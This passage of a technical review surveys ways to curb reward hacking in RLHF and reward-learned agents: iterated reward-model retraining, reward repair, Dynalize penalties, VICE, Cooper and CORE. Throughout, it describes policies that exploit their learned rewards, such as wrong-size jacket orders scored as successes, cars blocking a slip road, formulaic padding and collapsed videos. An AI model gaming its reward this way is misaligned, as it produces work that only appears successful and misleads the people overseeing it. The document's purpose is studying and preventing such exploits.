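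In each round, the latest version of the chat model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. A new reward model learned from these preferences, always starting from the same pretrained network. The chat model then trained on its ratings for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every method, and measured gold reward on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They varied three things that a developer has to carry from one round to the next:

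| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | newest round only; an equal sample from every round, with the total held fixed; all labels | all labels did best, and sampling slightly beat the newest round alone |
| Reward models | newest only; mean or minimum of all the models' ratings; one model with averaged weights | little difference at 70 million parameters; the mean and minimum improved markedly at 160 million |
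| Starting point of the chat model | original model; last round's model; a blend of earlier versions | the original was most reliable and last round's model did worst |

In the first round, gold reward collapsed as usual, becoming negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats from the original model. A chat model trained afresh from the original with later rounds' reward models kept a positive gold reward even at large KL divergences. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed with each round, but the gains became smaller and began to level off after the third. Every design still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

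Keeping all labels helps partly because it provides more data, since the last reward model learned from 4,000 comparisons and the first from 1,000. The first round was also below the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found, so it may have failed partly for lack of data. But the runs that kept only the newest labels used 1,000 comparisons every time and still improved substantially on the first round, which is good evidence that labels on the model's new output help even when the number of labels stays the same.

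Keeping the old labels also makes sense when the planner restarts, because the classifier has to score both early plans like those from round one and later plans like those from round three. Wolf and colleagues found that having a fixed-size sample cover every instruction exactly once made little difference, so the number of labels seems to matter more than spreading them evenly over tasks.

Some of the remaining error did not show up in average scores. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards on a common scale. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the chat model's answers had moved well beyond those in the training data, and they did so fastest in the first round. A developer who retests a retrained classifier should therefore check the highest scores separately.

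There is no guarantee that the rounds settle down. Wolf and colleagues relate them to *performative prediction*, the study of models whose outputs change the data they will later have to predict. Write $\phi$ for the classifier's weights and $\pi_\phi$ for the planner that results from training against it. The classifier is stable at $\phi^*$ if

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\phi^*}}\big[\text{loss}(x,\phi)\big]$$

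At that point, labelling the new planner's plans and retraining would give the same classifier again. The known proof of convergence assumes that a small change in the classifier causes only a small change in the planner's output. Reinforcement learning often breaks that condition, because a slightly different score can make a very different plan the best one.

### Where the planner starts the next round

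In the same experiments, continuing from the previous round's model was the riskiest choice. These runs overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward models had new labels. When each round started from the original chat model instead, with labels sampled in the same way, the results improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the answers. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even an improved reward model has no better answers to reinforce.

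The blend is a compromise. It moves the starting weights only part of the way towards the trained ones:

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_{k+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k} + \eta\,\theta^{\text{trained}}_{k}$$

With $\eta = 0$ the model restarts completely, and with $\eta = 1$ it continues from where it stopped. Blended runs improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but blending couldn't recover the seeds that had overoptimised most severely. Restarting also forces each round to relearn everything the last one achieved.

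The developer should use the audit to decide whether to continue training the current planner or go back to a checkpoint. Before training resumes, the new classifier should pass its tests on the chosen planner's plans. If no checkpoint is clean, or the planner's attempts at each task have become nearly identical, the developer should restart from the warm start and keep the new classifier. Larger planners may recover more easily than the small chat models in this study, but restarting is the option with the best evidence.

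### Reweighting the old labels

Sometimes the old data already contain the exploit, but too rarely for the classifier to learn from it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on its original labels every few updates, giving more weight to answers that the current model is now more likely to produce. This needs no new labels and improved on the baselines in summarisation and chat. (*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new labels, by adapting the reward model to unlabelled new answers after each pass of training.)

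In the jacket example, the weights would be the factors of 22 and 1.8 from above. A set of 3,000 old labels includes about 60 convincing failures, and the weights would raise their share of the training loss from 2% to 45%. The cost is precision. If $w$ is a plan's weight, the weighted set carries about as much information as

$$\frac{3{,}000}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} \approx \frac{3{,}000}{11.1} \approx 270$$

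ordinary labels. The method also needs the original planner's probability for every labelled plan, and it can't help with a kind of plan that the old data lack.

### Repairing a given reward function

A developer who already has a usable reward function may not want to learn a new one from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a handwritten reward function and learn a correction to add to it. In one of their four test environments, an agent should water tomatoes, but the handwritten function also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered. In another, self-driving cars should keep traffic flowing, but the handwritten reward is average speed, so the cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody can join the motorway.

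Each round of their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, trains a policy on the current reward and then pairs its attempts with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A labeller says which attempt in each pair is better, and the method refits the correction to all the preferences so far. Write $R$ for the given reward of a whole attempt, $g$ for the correction, and $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ for the better and worse attempts in a pair. The loss is

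$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(R+g) \;+\; \lambda_1\,\underset{R\text{ right}}{\text{avg}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2+g(\tau^-)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2\,\underset{R\text{ wrong}}{\text{avg}}\big[g(\tau^+)^2\big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second discourages changes on pairs that the given reward already ranks correctly. The third applies to pairs that the given reward ranks wrongly, and favours correcting them by lowering the worse attempt's reward rather than raising the better one's.

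Suppose a written reward for the jacket task omits the size, and the labeller prefers a clumsy order for the correct size, M, to a quick order for an L. Raising the reward for the M order would also reward its clumsy steps, whereas lowering the reward for the L order penalises the wrong size. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over the rounds, so enough preferences can override both assumptions.

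Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared this repair method with an online baseline that learns a reward from scratch. The baseline keeps several reward models, gathers up to 200 new attempts per round along with some from the reference policy, and requests preferences for the pairs the models are least certain about. After two updates, the repair method was well ahead of every alternative in three environments and level with the online baseline on traffic. At the end, it matched or beat every alternative. The baseline's performance often swung up and down as preferences accumulated, which is a serious problem for a developer who has to choose when to stop without seeing the true reward.

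The choice of pairs mattered as well as the loss. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied the same loss to methods that choose pairs differently, including one that selects the most uncertain pairs. Those methods needed more preferences in every environment except traffic, which is some evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement alone.

They also prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences, a label for every possible pair and a reward that fits all the labels. No real project will meet these conditions. The experiments used three seeds and preferences simulated from the true reward. In the glucose-control task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every error.

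A developer could keep an old reward classifier and fit a small correction to the new labels. That might preserve the scores that are already accurate, though these experiments didn't test learned classifiers.

### Dynalize and the exploits that came back

The results so far suggest that refreshing the reward model usually helps. But Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show that it can achieve little when training continues against the new reward model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to act as a counsellor and, separately, to write stories. They used a reward model trained on human preferences to provide the reward, and measured quality with outside benchmarks.

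With that reward alone, the score kept rising, but quality rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties while training runs. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits in the ones that scored above their group's average. It can add one penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and the reward becomes

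$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

A penalty stays on the list until no sampled answer triggers it. The table gives benchmark scores for the best checkpoint and the last one, step 200.

| Task | Reward model only: best → last | With penalties: best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Creative writing (scale of 0 to 100) | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

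The model that wrote the penalties also graded these benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other models graded the same counselling conversations and found gaps at least as large. The biggest improvement was on a criterion for natural, unformulaic replies, which is close to what the penalties target. The other four criteria rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points late in training.

Baldo and colleagues then tried to correct the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the counselling run. In each pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the other triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, retrained the reward model, and trained a counsellor on it without penalties. Quality again rose and then fell while the score kept rising.

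The reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, so the new pairs hadn't damaged its judgement of ordinary replies. But this accuracy tells a developer almost nothing about exploitation. If one test pair in a thousand contained a known exploit, correcting the model's errors on those pairs could raise accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a test set made before the new training run can't contain exploits that only appear during it. A developer needs a separate test on held-out examples of the known exploits, and a trial run to look for new ones.

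Dynalize found 15 bad habits when it ran with the retrained model, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original 20. One new habit, nearly the opposite of the old padding, was to close a conversation without any warmth, in replies as short as "Night." But several closely resemble earlier ones, such as asking two or more questions at once, or repeating the patient's words before asking anything. The retraining therefore seems to have failed both to remove some old exploits and to prevent new ones.

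This was a weak refresh, however. The better reply in each new pair had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, language models decided which replies triggered a penalty, and no psychologist labelled the new pairs. There was also only one round, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw improvement continue over several. Retraining didn't eliminate overoptimisation in either study.

Penalties can take effect only a few steps after a habit appears. In the jacket task, a penalty might apply to any plan whose final message names a size that no logged action selected. A penalty of 0.5 would cut a convincing failure's score from 0.95 to 0.45, well below the 0.90 of a sound plan. Even 0.1 would be enough, and it would do less harm to sound plans that the checking model flags by mistake. Penalties require many checks, though. A Dynalize run checks 512 answers at each of 200 steps, or 102,400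 in all.

### When the judge accepts the exploit

A refresh can only bring the classifier closer to the judge. If the judge can't see sizes, as in the earlier example, the first 3,000 labels would include about 60 wrong-size orders, all marked as successes. If the developer labels 1,000 new plans when such orders make up 45% of output, the refresh adds another 450 false successes.

The judge can make mistakes, as long as it accepts sound plans more often than wrong-size orders. Suppose it accepts 90% of sound plans and 60% of wrong-size orders. A new classifier that can recognise wrong-size orders will score them near 0.60, and training will favour sound plans again. If the judge instead accepts 95% of wrong-size orders, they will keep scoring higher than sound plans however many labels the developer buys.

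This problem couldn't arise in the experiments on iterated RLHF and reward repair, because the same reward supplied the labels and defined success. With a real judge, people should first check a few dozen of the highest-scoring plans that the judge accepts. If many of those plans fail, the developer should correct the judge before it labels anything else.

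## Updating the reward classifier continuously

Between refreshes, the planner trains against a fixed score and has time to learn to exploit it. The alternative is to update the classifier alongside the planner, every step or every few steps. Having the judge label plans that often would take about as much compute as using it to supply the reward directly, so the labels have to come from another source. Existing methods use known successes, simple program checks, or deliberately corrupted copies of good examples.

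### VICE, where every visited state is a negative

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents VICE, a method for training robots that starts from examples of success, such as camera images of the finished task. After each round of acting, a classifier learns to tell those examples from the states the robot visited, and the robot's policy then trains to raise the updated classifier's score, with no human labeling after the start. Luo and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

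The jacket example shows why this closes exploits. Suppose each training batch is half known successes and half new plans. If $p_+(x)$ is the share of known successes that are of kind $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is that kind's share of the planner's output, the score that minimises cross-entropy is

$$D(x) = \frac{p_+(x)}{p_+(x)+\pi(x)}$$

The table assumes that the known successes are all sound plans and that the classifier can recognise each kind of plan.

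| Stage of training | Sound plans | Convincing failures | Score of a sound plan | Score of a convincing failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 2% | 0.77 | 0 |
| If the exploit spread | 55% | 45% | 0.65 | 0 |
| Mostly succeeding | 90% | 0% | 0.53 | undetermined |
| Always succeeding | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | undetermined |

The frozen classifier gave convincing failures a score of 0.95. The updated classifier gives them 0 because they appear among the negatives and never among the known successes. A real classifier wouldn't reach 0 after one update, but each update would lower their score as long as the planner kept producing such plans.

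Continuous updating can't stop an exploit that the classifier can't detect from the records. If the records don't show the size, the classifier can't tell right orders from wrong ones, and both score about 0.76 at the start.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on known successes and states visited by a random policy. They also trained robots on the true result, with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five trials, for the version of each method in which the robot must reach the goal at least once.

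| Simulated task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer through a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walk a four-legged robot to a point | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Push an object to a point | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Training on the fixed classifier left the walking robot farther from its goal, on average, than where it started, 3 metres away. VICE did better than training on the true reward on two tasks, probably because VICE's score rises as the robot approaches the goal, while the true reward is zero until the robot arrives. Results on the walking task varied a lot between trials, so VICE's lead there is uncertain.

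### When the planner's successes count as failures

In the table for the jacket task, the score of a sound plan falls from 0.77 to 0.50 as the planner improves. The fall does little harm by itself, since failures still score lower. VICE also corrects for it by building the planner's own probability into the classifier:

$$D(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)+\pi(x)}$$

The network learns only $p_\theta$, which equals $p_+$ at the best fit. For a sound plan, $p_+$ is 1.0 whether sound plans make up 30% or 90% of the output.

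The more serious problem is that $p_+$ measures resemblance to the known successes. Suppose 80% of the known successes used the shop's filter menu and 20% used its search box. The planner now succeeds 90% of the time, and it uses the search box in 90% of those successes. Under the first formula, filter-menu orders score 0.90 and search-box orders score 0.20, although both deliver the right jacket. A third route that no known success used would score 0, the same as a wrong-size order. The classifier would push a planner that had found a better method back towards the old one.

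*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in a simple grid world, where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the yellow key". A classifier learned to tell the agent's attempts from expert demonstrations. When every attempt was labelled a failure, the agent could not master any of four levels. The researchers then used the true result, which the agent never saw, to remove successful attempts from the classifier's negative examples. This cut the experience needed by at least a factor of ten.

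That test requires knowing which attempts succeeded. Żołna and colleagues avoid this requirement by pairing each attempt with a different instruction, which it almost certainly doesn't satisfy. For example, a correct order for a size M jacket becomes a failed order for boots. These mismatches can be too easy to spot, and the classifier no longer sees the agent's attempts with their real instructions, so the agent can still exploit it. They therefore add other classifiers, including one that detects unfinished attempts, and report success rates approaching 100%.

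An earlier remedy leaves the highest-scoring states out of the negatives, on the theory that these are probably successes. This seems unwise for a planner that tends to exploit its reward, because convincing failures also score highly.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat the agent's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture. The average loss from calling every attempt a failure is then $\eta$ times the loss on successes plus $1-\eta$ times the loss on failures. The known successes give an estimate of the first part, so subtracting it leaves the loss on true failures:

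$$\mathcal{L} = \eta\,R_1(\text{known}) + \max\big(0,\; R_0(\text{attempts}) - \eta\,R_0(\text{known})\big)$$

$R_1$ is the average loss when the correct label is success, and $R_0$ is the average loss when it is failure. The original allows the second term to go slightly below zero. The optimal score becomes $\eta\,p_+(x)/\pi(x)$, capped at 1. If $\eta$ is 0.3 and sound plans make up 30% of output, a sound plan scores 1 instead of 0.77.

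Xu and Denil report large gains over ordinary adversarial imitation on robot tasks. For a planner, $\eta$ is its true success rate, so it has to be updated as that rate changes. If $\eta$ stays at 0.3 while the true rate reaches 0.9, sound plans score only 0.33. The judge's acceptance rate on a small random sample, corrected for the judge's errors, would be enough to track $\eta$. The method still assumes that the known successes are typical of the planner's own successes, so it doesn't solve the search-box problem.

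### Balancing and smoothing

In *REBOOT*, Hu, Rovinsky and colleagues (2023) used VICE to train a four-fingered robot hand from camera images. They say that such methods are often unstable and that strong smoothing is essential.

They first balance each batch, drawing half the images from the known successes and half from training. Suppose a developer has 400 success images and 19,600 states recorded during training. Without balancing, the best score for a sound plan at the start of the jacket example would be 0.06 instead of 0.77, because nearly all the images would be labeled as failures.

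They then smooth the classifier in two ways. *Mixup* blends pairs of images and their labels, so an image that is 70% success and 30% failure gets a label of 0.7. Singh and colleagues use it as well, because a classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 gives the robot no sense of getting closer. The second method is a *gradient penalty*, which adds to the loss

$$10\,\big(\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert - 1\big)^2$$

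This discourages the score from changing sharply when the image changes slightly. Both methods suit images better than plans. A developer can't average two action logs, though blending the network's internal representations of them might work. Smoothness is also less appropriate for plans, where changing one letter, from M to L, can turn a success into a failure.

### Cooper

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model and a language model together on maths problems. It starts from a program called Math-Verify, which extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference. The program is reliable when it accepts an answer but not when it rejects one. On 1,098 labelled answers, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones because it often failed to read unusual formats.

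Their reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and sees the problem, the reference answer and the model's solution. They trained it first on 58,700 solutions for which Math-Verify and a 4-billion-parameter judge agreed. Each step of joint training then works as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. GRPO updates the language model on those scores.
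3. Math-Verify finds solutions it accepts, and the system picks one at random as the positive example.
4. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again.
5. The reward model trains to score the original above the rewrite, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

If the system can't build a valid pair for a problem, it skips the reward model's update there.

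Training with a frozen reward model collapsed around step 120, when the average reward jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. With joint training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The table gives final results for two language models. Its averages are calculated from the five benchmark scores because two of the published averages for Qwen, including the 38.9% for the frozen reward model, don't match those scores.

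| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B: average of five | Llama-3.2-1B: MATH500 | Llama-3.2-1B: average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.6% | 54.6% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.7% | 29.2% | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify only | 57.6% | 57.5% | 34.2% | 42.2% |
| Joint training | 58.1% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 42.7% |

The improvement over the collapsed runs is large in both models. The gain over Math-Verify alone is about half a point in each and could easily be chance. When Hong and colleagues converted the joint model's scores to yes or no, its MATH500 result was 57.15%, slightly below Math-Verify's 57.55%. A developer who already has a good program for checking answers would gain little from adding the reward model.

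It is also unclear why joint training prevented the collapse. Hong and colleagues say the reward model closes exploits as the language model changes. But the reward model never trains on the language model's own wrong answers, only on pairs made of a right answer and a corrupted copy of it. The two may share most of their text, which would force the reward model to rely on the final answer. If that is what prevents the collapse, training the reward model on such pairs beforehand and then freezing it might work nearly as well. Hong and colleagues did not compare this with joint training.

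For the jacket task, a developer might have a script that can recognise a correct order on the confirmation pages of only a few shops. The pages it accepts could serve as positive examples, and copies edited to show a wrong size or price could serve as negatives. A reward model trained on these examples would then score orders from other shops, although nobody would have checked whether it scores those orders accurately.

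### CORE

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) continuously updates the reward model used to train a generator of short videos from text. The reward model scores the compressed representation that the generator works in, before any pixels exist. When the reward model was frozen and nothing else restrained the generator, exploitation was very fast, with videos blurring by step 15 and collapsing by step 100.

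CORE updates the reward model's small output network ten times for each update of the generator, each time on newly generated videos. If the reward model only compared real videos with generated ones, it could succeed by spotting harmless signs that a video was generated. CORE therefore adds real videos of poor quality, such as shaky ones. With $\ell$ for the reward model's rating, $g$ for a generated video, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ for a good and a poor real video for the same prompt, the loss is

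$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{\ell(g)-\ell(r^+)})\big] + 0.5\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1+e^{\ell(r^-)-\ell(r^+)})\big]$$

Each term is a Bradley–Terry loss for one pair. The generated video always counts as the loser of its pair, however good it is, so the false-negative problem from VICE remains. The second term still bases part of the training on differences in quality.

The generator's main loss is $\max(0,\ \ell(r^+)-\ell(g))$. It falls to zero once the generated video $g$ scores as high as the matching real video $r^+$, which happened in 44% of updates. Two *anchors* also keep the generator close to real data. One continues the generator's original training on real videos, and the other moves the reward model's internal features for generated videos towards those for real ones.

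The table uses VBench, a public set of video measures. "Motion" is the share of videos with noticeable movement, and the average covers six measures.

| Training | Motion | Image quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.1 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Frozen reward model, step 500 | 67.1 | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| Updated reward model without CORE's safeguards, step 350 | 83.7 | 62.7 | 82.0 |
| The same run, step 450 | 16.7 | 57.6 | 71.9 |
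| CORE, main result | 86.7 | 64.4 | 84.1 |
| CORE, two runs in the appendix | 81.9 and 84.7 | 61.2 and 61.5 | 81.0 and 81.4 |

The appendix lists results for every run, but the main result isn't among them. The two CORE runs listed have more motion than the original generator but worse image quality, and their averages are no higher, so it is doubtful that CORE improves videos overall. There is better evidence that updating the reward model isn't enough, because the run without the safeguards ended with nearly static videos. Su and colleagues also compared two targets from the same starting point. After 100 steps, motion was 56.9 when the generator was trained to reach a fixed high score and 69.4 when it only had to match the real video. The difference is nine videos out of 72, and 100 steps is a short test of stability.

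Some of this should carry over to planners. A developer can train the classifier on the planner's latest plans and include known failures from other sources, so that it doesn't just learn to recognise the planner's style. A simple equivalent of the relative target is to give a plan no extra reward for scoring above a known success at the same task.

Other parts of CORE won't transfer to planners. CORE's generator receives gradients through the reward model, which show how to change each number to raise the score. A planner trained with GRPO receives only the scores, so it may exploit the reward model more slowly, making constant updates less necessary. CORE also has a good real video for every prompt, while a developer may have no known successful plan for most requests. Training a planner to stay close to known successes would penalise new plans that work.

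### Objections to joint training

One objection to continuous updates is that the planner's reward keeps changing during training. GRPO partly avoids this problem because it compares plans within a group, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect. Algorithms that reuse old experience need an extra step. Singh and colleagues recalculate the reward of each stored state with the current classifier whenever training uses it. The average score also no longer measures progress, since it can fall as the planner improves. To compare scores over time, a developer also has to score plans with a frozen copy of the classifier.

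Slower updates are the usual remedy, and the evidence favours slowing the planner more than the classifier. In the runs by Su and colleagues without the safeguards, cutting the generator's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ delayed the collapse from about step 450 to step 750. Averaging the generator's weights over time also slowed the decline, but neither change prevented it.

Forgetting is a second danger. Once the planner stops ordering the wrong size, such orders disappear from the new negatives and their score is no longer determined, which is why the formula gives 0/0 for them in the last two rows of the VICE table. If later updates happen to raise that score, the planner can return to the old exploit. The obvious remedy is to keep old examples in the training mix, which is called *replay*. If wrong-size orders made up 45% of the first 1,000 plans and none of the next 9,000, they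 are still 4.5% of all stored plans.

Singh and colleagues draw VICE's negatives from a store of past states to save robot time, but they didn't test whether this prevents forgetting. Better, though indirect, evidence comes from iterated RLHF, where keeping all the labels worked best. Hong and colleagues found that their reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% throughout joint training. That suggests the model didn't lose general accuracy, but the test contained no exploits from the run. The developer should therefore reserve part of each batch for known exploits and hold some of those exploits back for testing. Replay under VICE also keeps old successes labelled as failures, so stored plans need real labels where possible.

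The hardest problem is an error that the planner and classifier share. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. Suppose again that the records don't show the size. Under VICE, a planner that orders whatever is in stock can end up with every order scoring 0.5, the same as the known successes. The classifier can't reduce its loss and the planner can't raise its reward, so the run appears to have converged. SAGE, which uses one model as both planner and critic, carries a similar risk.

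Anchor examples help only if they contain the distinction the classifier is missing. Adding more anchors whose records omit the size would not help, so the developer needs outside audits. In the collapsing video runs, measures of consistency between frames rose, which could have been mistaken for improvement. A separate measure of motion showed that the videos had stopped moving. No study seems to have tested how often joint training needs such audits.

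### Rounds or continuous updates

Neither Hong and colleagues nor Su and colleagues compared continuous updates with rounds of relabelling. Su and colleagues argue that rounds are too slow for their generator, whose outputs stop resembling the reward model's training data within a few hundred updates. That is a good reason to update continuously in their setting, but a developer can also shorten the rounds or lower the planner's learning rate.

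For a planner that depends on judge labels, updating the classifier in rounds is usually better than updating it continuously. A judge or a person can label a few hundred well-chosen plans between rounds, but labeling every batch would be expensive. Rounds also let the developer test a fixed classifier before the planner trains on it. With continuous updates, a classifier that passed its tests at step 100 has changed by step 110. Rounds are also safer when tasks have many valid solutions, because a method that treats unfamiliar plans as failures will suppress good ones.

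Continuous updates make more sense when exploits spread faster than people can audit them and a cheap source of labels is almost always right about the plans it accepts. Even then, the developer should save the classifier with the planner at each checkpoint, and restore both if known exploits begin to score higher.

As a compromise, Xu and Denil suggest leaving the reward model fixed and continuously training a second classifier to recognise inputs on which the reward model is reliable. Its positive examples are the reward model's own training data, and its unlabelled examples are the agent's new experience, so training it doesn't require judging whether the agent succeeded. The agent gets the usual reward when the second classifier's output is above 0.5 and no reward otherwise. Until the next round of labels, this could limit a planner's exploits that depend on unfamiliar plans, but it would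 also withhold reward from good new methods. It wouldn't catch wrong-size orders that were in the labelled data from the start.
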